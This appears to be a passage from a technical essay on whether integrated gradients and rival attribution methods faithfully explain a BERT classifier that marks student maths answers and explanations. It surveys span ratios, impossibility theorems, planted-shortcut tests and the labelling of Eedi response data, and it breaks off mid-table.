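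This matters for marking because a good marker checks the answer and the explanation together. A classifier with the score *ae* responds only when both are present, while one with the score 0.5*a* + 0.5*e* treats them as separate evidence. When both are present, IG gives each of them 0.5 under either classifier. If the score is instead min(*a*, *e*), with *a* = 1 and *e* = 3, IG gives all the credit to *a*, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function as an example, say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective, and acknowledge that their method does not address interactions.

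*Explaining Explanations* (2020) proposes Integrated Hessians, which applies IG to its own attributions and reports a separate score for each pair of features. On the example, it gives 2.25 for the answer alone, 1.25 for the explanation alone and 0.5 for the pair, so half of the interaction is still included in the individual scores. With only two spans, running the model on all four combinations of present and blank spans gives the interaction more directly. The outputs are 0, 2, 1 and 4, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

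### From token scores to a span ratio

The span ratio is the attribution to the answer span divided by the attribution to the explanation span. With *s* for a token's score, its simplest form is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{answer}} s_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{explanation}} s_i}$$

To compute the ratio, a researcher has to make several choices that the IG formula leaves open, and some of them can move the ratio from one side of 1 to the other. A ratio above 1 seems to mean that the answer dominated the verdict, but it may instead reflect those choices.

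One choice is whether *F* is a logit or a probability. For a plain gradient with two classes, this doesn't change the ratio, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) cancels. For IG, that factor changes along the path, so using the probability gives more weight to the part of the path where the classifier is undecided. If the score in the worked example is a logit, converting it to a probability changes the ratio from 1.67 to about 1.75. The shift can be larger in practice. Bastings and colleagues found that the choice affected IG's results but hardly affected the simpler gradient methods.

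The researcher also has to choose which class's logit to explain. In the earlier example, the classifier's logits for the student's response were 3 for "sound reasoning" and 1 for the true class, "flawed reasoning". Suppose that her correct answer adds 2 to both logits, because it rules out "wrong answer", and that her explanation adds 1 to "sound" and 0.2 to "flawed". The ratio is then 2 for the predicted class and 10 for the true class. For the difference between the two logits it is 0, because the answer doesn't affect the choice between "sound" and "flawed", which is the choice that matters in a flawed-reasoning case. Explaining the predicted class also makes it harder to compare missed cases with detected ones. The predicted class is "sound" in the missed cases and "flawed" in the detected ones, so a change in the ratio may reflect the change of class.

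Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They also advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) uses this check to compare two alternatives, the mask token, which BERT's pretraining uses to hide words, and the padding token, which fills unused space. For an input of 25 tokens, the model's output was 0.05 with masks and 0.80 with padding. Even masks are not always neutral, since the output for a single token was 1.36 with a mask and 1.40 with padding.

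A neutral baseline is harder to define for a marking classifier, because its class probabilities always add up to 1. If the classifier gives a blank response a 60 per cent chance of being sound and the real response 90 per cent, IG attributes only the 30-point difference and doesn't explain the initial 60 per cent. Averaging over several baselines, such as other students' responses, avoids relying on one artificial input, but the researcher still has to choose which responses to include.

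The number of steps is easier to choose than the baseline, because we can use completeness to check whether the sum is too coarse. This check doesn't show whether the baseline is a good one, since completeness holds for every baseline.

IG then gives 768 values per token, which the researcher has to reduce to one. Adding them preserves completeness. Taking a norm, such as the square root of the sum of squares, discards the signs, so the results no longer add up to the change in output. Signs also matter when combining tokens, because some words in an explanation may raise the score while others lower it. If two such words have values of +0.90 and −0.85, they sum to 0.05, and an answer span with 0.50 gives an answer-to-explanation ratio of 10. With absolute values, the explanation has 1.75 and the ratio is 0.29. Signed sums measure each span's net effect on the score, while absolute sums measure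 the total size of the effects in both directions. A signed ratio can also be negative, in which case "answer-dominant" has no clear meaning.

The last decision is whether to add up or average the scores in each span. Suppose the answer "−3" has two tokens, with scores of 0.30 and 0.20, and the explanation has sixteen tokens whose scores total 0.80.

| | Tokens | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer span | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
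| Explanation span | 16 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Span ratio | | 0.625 | 5 |

The explanation has the larger total attribution, but the answer has the larger mean attribution per token. The ratio of sums and the ratio of means differ by a factor of the number of explanation tokens divided by the number of answer tokens, which is 8 here. Comparing sums shows which span moved the verdict more, while comparing means shows which span's tokens were more influential on average. Imran and Bulathwela report ratios of 1.19 for the flawed-reasoning cases that their classifier missed and 0.68 for those it detected, but they don't state whether they used sums or means.

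Length can also distort comparisons between groups of responses. If per-token scores stay the same, doubling the length of an explanation halves the answer-to-explanation ratio of summed scores but leaves the ratio of mean scores unchanged. A group with shorter explanations may therefore look more answer-dominant by sums even if the classifier treats both groups alike.

Averaging the ratios over responses adds another distortion. If the answer-to-explanation ratio is 2 for one response and 0.5 for another, the average is 1.25, which suggests that the answer dominates. But the explanation-to-answer ratios also average 1.25. Averaging the logarithms avoids this, provided that the ratios are positive. The ratio also leaves out the question, the separators and the classification token, so a ratio of 2 could describe two spans that account for nearly all of the attribution or very little of it.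 Each span's share of the attribution is therefore worth reporting alongside the ratio.

### Rival methods

The gradient norm gives each token the length of its gradient vector:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \right\rVert$$

The gradient norm needs no baseline and only one gradient computation. It measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a token, but not whether the token raised or lowered the output, and it is vulnerable to saturation. It still did better than integrated gradients at finding the cues that Bastings and colleagues planted in BERT's training data.

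Gradient times input multiplies each number in the token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \cdot x_i$$

This restores the sign. It equals IG with a zero baseline and a single step, so it has the same saturation problem as the plain gradient.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses no gradients. It makes many copies of the text with random subsets of tokens masked or deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which tokens are present. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and the coefficients are the attributions. On the worked example, with the four combinations weighted equally, LIME gives 2.5 and 1.5, the same as IG from a blank baseline. The linear model has no term for the interaction, so it too divides the interaction between the spans. Bau Lab's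 *Week 7*, a teaching page on attribution, recommends caution when using LIME on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, and cites a research finding that transformers cannot represent purely additive functions.

LIME also depends on how the classifier reacts to texts with missing words. IG has a related weakness, because a point halfway between the embedding of "negatives" and a vector of zeros may be far from any word's embedding, and the classifier was never trained on such points. Discretized integrated gradients keeps the path close to the embeddings of real words. Sinha Roy and Kundu refined this method by placing evenly spaced points on the straight line, finding a nearby word for each, and adjusting that word's embedding so that every coordinate moves steadily from the baseline to the input.

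Their method takes more computation than either IG or the earlier discretized version, and its attributions add up only approximately to the total that completeness requires. On three sets of film reviews, the median error for BERT was 15 to 26 per cent, compared with 44 to 110 per cent for the earlier version. Errors of that size could change a span ratio considerably if they fall mostly on one span.

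### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods and questions, no choice of settings can guarantee that the scores reveal what the classifier depends on. The methods are those that are both complete and linear. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG is one of these methods, and so is SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value.

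The theorems concern how the output behaves when one feature varies within a small interval around its actual value, for example whether the output changes at all. They assume that the feature can take continuous values around the input and that the baseline puts some weight outside the interval. They also assume that the set of possible models includes every model that shows the behaviour in question inside the interval and is piecewise linear outside it. Networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

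Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. For example, with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness fixes the attribution at *f*(1) − *f*(0). One model rises from 0 to 1 before the feature reaches 0.9 and is flat from 0.9 to 1.1. Another is 0 at the baseline and rises steeply between 0.9 and 1.1, passing through 1 at the input. Both have an attribution of 1, although only the second responds to small changes in the input. A third model equals 1 everywhere, so it matches the first on that interval, but its attribution is 0.

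It follows that no rule for interpreting the attributions can reliably separate two behaviours. Let the sensitivity of a rule be its worst-case probability of detecting a dependence that exists, and its specificity its worst-case probability of clearing a model without one. (This sensitivity is unrelated to the axiom.) Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin already achieves equality. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, so summing token scores over a span does not avoid it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) does find that scoring groups helps with a different problem, which is that scores for single features cannot represent even simple functions of correlated features.

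These theorems describe the worst case over all models in the class, so they do not show that IG is wrong about a particular trained model, such as a fine-tuned BERT. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets, and used the attributions to predict whether the output depended on a feature and in which direction. IG and SHAP performed close to chance in nearly all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. None of the datasets were text, so experiments with known shortcuts are still needed to measure how often IG fails on fine-tuned text classifiers.

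*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the features are collinear, meaning they vary together. Answers and explanations in student work tend to vary together. Since retraining can change which feature a classifier relies on, a span ratio from one training run may not hold for the next.

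Narrower questions are easier to answer. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. If the question concerns only infinitesimally small changes, the plain gradient answers it correctly, whereas IG may not, because IG also depends on what the model does far away, near the baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose that the output never changes faster than *L* times the change in the input. To detect whether a change of up to δ in one feature can move the output by ε, *n* random trials give a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

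$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials reach 92 per cent. For ten features at once, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to reach 90 per cent.

A researcher studying a marking classifier can narrow the question further, to the difference between two particular responses. In the worked example, the baseline (1, 0) gave the explanation an attribution of 2, which is *f*(1, 1) − *f*(1, 0). When only one span differs between the baseline and the input, completeness guarantees that the span's total equals the change in output. The theorem does not apply to this comparison, because the question now specifies the baseline. But the researcher can get the same total without gradients by running the classifier on both responses and subtracting the outputs.

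## Tests with planted shortcuts

To measure how often integrated gradients picks out the wrong words, researchers need a fine-tuned text classifier for which they already know the right ones. They create one by planting a shortcut. They insert a cue into the training data, set the labels to match it, train the classifier and confirm that its predictions follow the cue. A faithful attribution method should then give the cue tokens the highest scores. A method that doesn't has misidentified what the classifier relies on, even if the words it highlights look sensible.

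### Invented tokens in BERT

Bastings and colleagues planted cues in three datasets with two classes each. SST2 has extracts from film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average. IMDB has film reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity has comments from Wikipedia, 9 per cent of them toxic. The researchers copied randomly chosen examples, inserted invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data, and set the label of each copy by one of these rules:

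| Cue | Rule for the label | Tokens to find |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1 | 1 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if another special token is also present | 2 |
| Ordered pair | "#0" and "#1" are both present, and whichever comes first gives the class | 2 |

The copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted just one of the tokens into some of the original examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

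The BERT classifiers trained with the cue were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time on a test set where every example contained it. BERT classifiers trained on the original data were right 50 per cent of the time on the same examples, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. Together these results show that the cue tokens determined the predictions. Accuracy on the ordinary test data fell by at most 0.6 points, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the shortcut.

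The main measure is precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of cue tokens. For a set *D* of test examples, it is

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{\left|\,\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{cue}(x)\,\right|}{k}$$

Precision is the average share of the cue tokens that appear among the *k* highest-scoring tokens. For a two-token cue, a precision of 0.5 means the method found one of the two tokens on average. The table gives the results for BERT, and the three numbers in each cell are for SST2, IMDB and Toxicity, in that order.

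| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
| IG, mask baseline | 0.71, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.79, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.47, 0.46 | 0.14, 0.27, 0.18 |

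The gradient norm, the crudest method here, reached a precision of at least 0.99 on seven of the nine sets. IG explained the logit in all three of its rows, and even its best version ranged from 0.47 to 0.99. The zero baseline, recommended for text in the original IG paper, ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. Precision understates how low a method can rank the second cue token. For the token-in-context cue in IMDB, both cue tokens appeared within the top 2 places on average with the gradient norm, and within the top 110 with IG from a mask baseline.

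With a zero baseline, IG was no more precise with 1,000 steps than with 100, and gradient times input, which takes a single step, matched both. Other settings mattered far more. With the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered IG's precision on the single-token cue in Toxicity from 0.69 to 0.27. The gradient score was also sensitive to how it was computed. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its norm lowered precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

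The methods ranked differently when Bastings and colleagues ran the same tests on an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. IG with a zero baseline scored at least 0.99 on the single-token cues and between 0.67 and 0.95 on the others, while the gradient norm fell to about 0.5 on all six two-token sets. The researchers suspect that BERT's residual connections, which pass each layer's input on alongside its output, make its gradients less noisy. How well a method does on one architecture is a poor guide to how well it will do on another. The results come from one training run per model, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

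The gap between the gradient norm and IG is large enough to matter to someone studying a BERT classifier, although the gradient norm's scores, unlike IG's, are unsigned.

### Actor names in GPT-2

Invented tokens that determine the label are an extreme kind of cue. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names, a cue that could plausibly occur by accident. They cut film reviews to two sentences each and replaced the actors' names in a few of them, inserting one arbitrarily chosen actor, such as Tom Hanks, only into positive reviews and another, such as Nicolas Cage, only into negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the reviews.

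The cue appeared in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews. The paper once prints this as 0.03 per cent, but it gives the number as 72, and 72 of the 24,862 training reviews is 0.3 per cent. To measure the effect, Eshuijs and colleagues put the "wrong" name into each test review:

| True class | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
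| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Accuracy fell by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 points on negative ones, an average of 33. This is a large effect for 72 reviews, and it is consistent with the finding on Qwen3-1.7B that the number of examples can matter more than their share of the data.

These are averages over four pairs of actors, and the results varied between pairs. At 0.3 per cent, the misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by between 24 and 51 points. At 0.1 per cent, it lowered accuracy by about 15 points for two of the pairs and by less than 1 point for the other two. A classifier may therefore not learn a shortcut planted in its training data, and a researcher who doesn't check its predictions might blame an attribution method for missing it. Even when a name appeared in 0.1 per cent of the reviews and matched the label only 80 per cent of the time,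 accuracy fell by 4 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues then used path patching to look for the parts of the network responsible. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name of the same length. They then copied one component's output from the second run into the first and measured how much this changed the difference between the two labels' logits. The largest direct effects came from three attention heads, which copy information between tokens, all in the last two of GPT-2's twelve layers. These heads drew mainly on the first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Transferring only this pathway from a run with the planted name into a run with a neutral name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points for the planted name itself.

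This gave them a new attribution method, head-based token attribution. It first selects the set *H* of heads whose output shifts the label logits by more than a threshold. The score of token *i* is then

$$s_i = \sum_{h \in H} A_{h,i}\, \mathrm{LD}(x_i W_h)$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head *h* pays to the token from the last position in the text, $x_i$ is the token's list of numbers on entering that layer, $W_h$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and LD is the resulting difference between the two label logits. A token scores highly if the head attends to it and what the head copies from it favours one of the labels.

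They compared the head-based method with IG and LIME, using a different test from Bastings and colleagues. They put the planted name and then a random name into the same 1,000 positive reviews, and measured how well each method's scores separated the two. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted name scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, and Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between the two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. The head-based method and LIME both did better than IG. Their AUROCs were about the same, but the head-based method had a larger Cohen's *d*, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. The test also favoured the head-based method, because its designers built it from what they had learned about this same shortcut.

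The last experiment disabled the heads that the method had selected. The average accuracy loss caused by the misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than 1 point. This is good evidence that the heads carry the shortcut and contribute little else to the task. The remaining loss was 0.8 points on positive reviews and 11.3 on negative ones. The accuracies before the heads were disabled match those of the model trained on Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, so the 6-point figure seems to come from one pair of actors. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones.

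The head-based method would need care with a marking classifier because the layers mix information between tokens. A model that uses the whole sentence properly may store its conclusion at the full stop, which then gets a high score. GPT-2 limits this problem because information flows only forwards, but in BERT it flows both ways, so a high score at the position of the "−3" could reflect information from the explanation.

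### Position, word type and length

When a classifier has found nothing useful in a text, its attributions still have to go somewhere. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked at where they go. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, such as strings of full stops and commas. Nothing in the sequences predicted the labels, and the classifiers duly performed at chance. Kamp and colleagues recorded which token each attribution method ranked first over 1,000 test sequences and ten training runs, and compared the distribution *P* of those top tokens with a uniform one, *U*. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance

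$$\mathrm{JS}(P, U) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+U)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 if every position (or every type of token) comes first equally often, and it can't exceed 1. These are the averages over their three artificial datasets:

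| Method | BERT, position | BERT, token type | ModernBERT, position | ModernBERT, token type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The plain gradient, which did so well at finding invented tokens in BERT, is the most biased method in Kamp and colleagues' tests, and IG is among the least. The two results are compatible because Bastings and colleagues measured whether a strong cue stands out from the noise, whereas Kamp and colleagues measured how the noise is distributed when there is no cue. The results also depend on how each team reduced the gradient to one number per token, which made a large difference in the earlier tests.

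A uniform distribution may not be the right standard, because a classifier trained on random labels still produces outputs that vary with the input, and it may actually respond more to the start or the end of a text. If so, an attribution that gives more weight to that part is faithful. But the methods gave conflicting attributions for the same trained models, so they can't all have been faithful. In every combination of model and dataset, the method whose distribution of attribution across positions differed most from the others was also the furthest from uniform.

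Two popular tests of faithfulness detected none of this. They measure how the predicted probability changes when a researcher keeps only the top-ranked tokens or removes them. Both changes were about zero for the plain gradient and for most of the other methods. A classifier that has learned nothing hardly changes its output whichever token is removed.

Kamp and colleagues also trained both models to recognise statements about causes, and both reached F1 scores above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, shown in all six orders, so a faithful method should have favoured each position equally often. For BERT, the top token fell somewhat more often in the last sentence. If a developer puts a student's explanation after the answer, as in the example of (−8) − (−5), this tendency would inflate the explanation's share. Swapping the two spans and recomputing the scores would show by how much, although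 the swap might also change the classifier's behaviour.

Text length is a bigger problem. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a short message containing a made-up password in a long irrelevant text, then asked the model for the password at the end. When the model answered correctly, they computed attributions for the answer and added up the share that went to the message, the question and the opening instructions, which should have been nearly all of it.

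| Method, on Mistral-7B | Share on relevant tokens, 1,000-token input | Share on relevant tokens, 10,000-token input |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| AT2, a linear model of attention | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3% | 15.4% |

In the longer inputs, every existing method tested assigned more than 90 per cent of the attribution to irrelevant tokens. IG was not tested. Much of the misplaced attribution went to punctuation and common words such as "the". The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method, which searches for the smallest increases in attention that make the model more likely to give its answer. It did much better than the rest but still assigned most of the attribution to irrelevant tokens.

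The other rows should be read against the first, which gives the relevant tokens' share of the text. With AT2, the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 times as much at 10,000, so by that measure the method improved with length. The relevant tokens' share of the total score fell only because thousands of other tokens each added a small amount. The ranking of tokens can still be useful when the total is not. In a separate test with Qwen3-14B, removing the half of the tokens with the lowest gradient norms left the model's accuracy on questions at 79.6 per cent, compared with 45.5 per cent when tokens were removed without using the attributions.

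Student responses are far shorter than this, but sums cause the same problem. Suppose a classifier uses only the answer, which has two tokens, while the explanation has sixteen, and each answer token scores 3.3 times as much as an explanation token. The ratio of sums is then 6.6 to 16, or 0.41, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the explanation dominated. The ratio of means would be 3.3. A low ratio of sums is therefore weak evidence that a classifier used the explanation, and it gets weaker as explanations grow longer.

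### Scoring whole blocks of the input

The tests described so far score single tokens. The span ratio compares blocks of tokens, and two studies have tested attributions at that level. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of examples from which to infer a rule. Most of the examples fitted two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number. One example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", showed which rule was right. Using only cases that the model had answered correctly, they added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the decisive example scored highest.

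The tests covered six tasks and six models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Among the gradient-based methods, the gradient norm was usually the best, and IG was the worst on all six tasks. This agrees with the result for BERT, but IG was at a disadvantage because it explained only the probability of the right answer, while the other methods explained why the model preferred that answer to the one given by the rival rule. IG was less accurate with a padding baseline than with a baseline of zeros, so the best baseline has to be found separately for each kind of model.

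Blocking the model's attention to one part of the input at a time worked best overall, but it also failed when the model's default rule was the correct one. In one task, with the decisive example removed, Gemma-2-2B still answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly when the true rule was its default, but only 0.5 per cent when it was the other rule. In the first case, removing the example changed little, and no token was responsible for the answer. A marking classifier could have a similar default. If it labels every response "sound" unless something looks wrong, the cause of a "sound" verdict isn't in the answer span or the explanation span.

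In an appendix, Ye and colleagues report a test in which a 27-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They measured how the attribution for the final answer was split between that reasoning and the examples.

| Method | Share on the reasoning, adding token scores | Share on the reasoning, taking the highest token score |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention | 82.1% | 82.1% |
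| Gradient norm | 35.4% | 19.2% |
| Gradient times input | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.9% | 7.5% |

Nobody knows the true share here, so we can't use the table to judge which method is right, but the choice greatly affects the result. For the same model and answers, the ratio of the examples' IG attribution to the reasoning's is 1.3 if one adds the token scores in each block and 12.3 if one takes the highest.

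Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, knew which block of the input, image or text, decided each classifier's output. Each input paired an image of a handwritten digit with a short text record containing another number. They trained one classifier to report the digit in the image, so the image had to decide its output, and a second to report the number in the text, so the text had to decide its output. They then counted how often each method gave the larger share of the attribution to the right block.

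| Method | Correct when the image decides | Correct when the text decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| Counterfactual modality attribution | 100% | 100% |

Gradient times input favoured images, perhaps because an image supplies many more numbers than a short record does. It gave images 77.3 per cent of the attribution even on the second classifier, where the text decided everything, so its excellent result on the first classifier was misleading. MM-SHAP, which adds up Shapley values for pieces of the image and the text, favoured text. Testing a method only on a classifier with an answer shortcut could mislead a researcher in the same way, since a method that always favours short answer spans would pass.

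The two methods that were always right both treat each block as a unit and score the interaction between the blocks separately. Hasić and colleagues' own method looks for an altered image and an altered text that together change the prediction. It then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and altered blocks, much like the calculation with blank and present spans for *f*(*a*, *e*). This comparison did not include IG either.

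They also used the scores to search for shortcuts by flagging inputs whose attribution profile was unusual for that classifier. When they planted a small marker in 2 per cent of the digit images, their method separated predictions that followed the marker from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987. This works because the shortcut is rare, and Hasić and colleagues note that a common shortcut may look typical. The answer rule fits nearly all the student responses, so if a classifier followed it everywhere, the method would find nothing unusual to flag.

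### Cues that nobody suspects

All these researchers knew which cue they had planted, but a developer usually doesn't know which cues a model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when the cue is unknown. They used images, namely X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the cue. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured the percentage that the model then moved to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85 per cent moved, and "normal" if fewer than 10 per cent moved for every cue.

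Using both spurious and normal models, Adebayo and colleagues tested each attribution method, including IG, with and without knowledge of the cue. When they knew the cue and it was visible, as with the tag and the stripes, the attributions highlighted it. The attributions were less effective for the blur. To imitate a developer who knows nothing about the cue, the researchers compared each method's explanations for the spurious and normal models on clean images. If the explanations look alike, the developer has no warning of the shortcut, and none of the methods reliably revealed the difference.

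The attributions also sometimes highlighted a cue in a normal model that did not depend on it. This is the more worrying result for a researcher who already suspects the answer span, because a high score on the "−3" would seem to confirm the suspicion even if it were false. The researcher can guard against this by computing the same scores for a classifier known not to have the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. No type of explanation helped the unwarned participants spot the faulty models. Only one type helped the warned participants, and only when the cues were visible. It tests a model's dependence on a concept that the user names in advance. The only attribution method in the user study, a smoothed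 version of the gradient, helped neither group.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on the same approach, adds a measure meant to compare every type of explanation, and argues that some types may be able to detect unknown cues after all. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. Two models' explanations can differ statistically without a person being able to see the difference, and a developer with only one model has nothing to compare it with.

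Text also has shortcuts like the blur. A classifier might rely on an explanation's length or fluency, which no set of highlighted words would make obvious. Bastings and colleagues therefore tested only cues made of particular tokens. A span ratio can't distinguish reliance on length or fluency from real use of the reasoning. If the classifier responds to fluency, the attribution goes to the explanation span, and the ratio falls just as it would if the classifier had checked the argument.

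### From planted tokens to answers and explanations

The answer shortcut most resembles the planted token-in-context cue, because whether "−3" is correct depends on the question, so the classifier needs both the answer and something that identifies the question. On that cue, IG with a mask baseline had a precision of 0.50 to 0.62 on BERT, which means it typically found about one of the two tokens. If it missed the question token, the span ratio would be unaffected, but if it missed the answer, the ratio would be far too low. The student's habit of repeating her answer makes this worse, because a classifier could take the "−3" from the end of her explanation, and a perfectly faithful attribution would then credit the explanation span for an answer shortcut.

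The failures carry over to natural text better than the successes do. If IG can miss an invented token that determines the label in a 20-token sentence, there is no reason to expect it to do better with natural wording, where the evidence is spread over many words. The gradient norm's near-perfect score carries over less well because the planted tokens had no meaning apart from the label, whereas a student's answer is legitimate evidence. Precision at *k* also measures only whether a method ranks the tokens correctly. A span ratio of 1.19 depends on the size of the scores, and the tests on BERT and GPT-2 don't show that IG gets the sizes right.

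A scale would make the ratio easier to interpret, and the experiment with images and text suggests how to get one. A researcher could use the student responses to train two more BERT classifiers, one on labels that depend only on the answer and one on labels that depend only on the explanation. The researcher would first have to make the answers and explanations vary independently, by pairing some sound explanations with wrong answers and some flawed ones with correct answers. After checking that each classifier follows its intended span, the researcher would compute the span ratio for both on the same responses. If the two sets of ratios hardly overlapped, a ratio from the original marking classifier could be placed on the scale between them. If they overlapped heavily, the ratio would be weak evidence of which span the classifier had used.

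## An observed classifier that marks student answers

Imran and Bulathwela computed span ratios for a classifier trained on ordinary student responses, but they had no scale of this kind to compare them with. Nobody planted a shortcut in their data, so nobody knows which tokens a faithful attribution should highlight. Much of the argument therefore relies on the classifier's errors, which depend on the questions the students answered and on how people labelled the explanations.

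### The responses and their labels

Imran and Bulathwela used 20,964 responses to 15 multiple-choice questions from Eedi. Each wrong option corresponds to a particular misconception, and students could explain their choice in their own words. Human raters sorted the responses into three groups: correct answers with sound reasoning (60 per cent), wrong answers that show a misconception (38 per cent) and correct answers with flawed reasoning (1.6 per cent, or 343 responses). The test set contains 61 of the 343, which leaves at most 282 for training.

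The responses come from a larger collection, built for a 2025 competition in which teams trained models to predict students' misconceptions. The full collection contains 36,695 responses, according to *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers describe the labelling in The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025). Fifteen annotators with tutoring experience first decided whether each explanation was correct. If it was incorrect, they decided whether it contained an error from a prepared list, and then which one. They gave the label "neither" to explanations that were vague or wrong in some other way. Imran and Bulathwela's three groups do not include "neither", so their classifiers faced an easier task than a teacher who has to mark everything.

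The labels are also noisy. One question shows a triangle divided into nine small ones, six of them shaded, and asks what fraction is not shaded. Two students chose the correct option and wrote "1/3 of the 9 triangles are shaded, so 3/9=1/3", which confuses the shaded triangles with the unshaded ones. The annotators labelled one response correct and the other "neither". *Teaching Machines to Spot Human Errors in Math Assignments* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports that, according to Eedi cofounder Simon Woodhead, the competition used a broader definition of "misconception" than the company normally does. Some of a classifier's apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about the label.

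### Questions that flawed methods answer correctly

The 343 flawed-reasoning cases are spread very unevenly over the 15 questions:

| Question | Flawed-reasoning cases | Share of the 343 |
|---|---|---|
| (−8) − (−5) | 138 | 40.2% |
| Find A if A/10 = 9/15 | 107 | 31.2% |
| ½ ÷ 6 | 19 | 5.5% |
| Dot patterns | 17 | 5.0% |
| Comparing decimals | 16 | 4.7% |
| The other ten questions | 46 | 13.4% |

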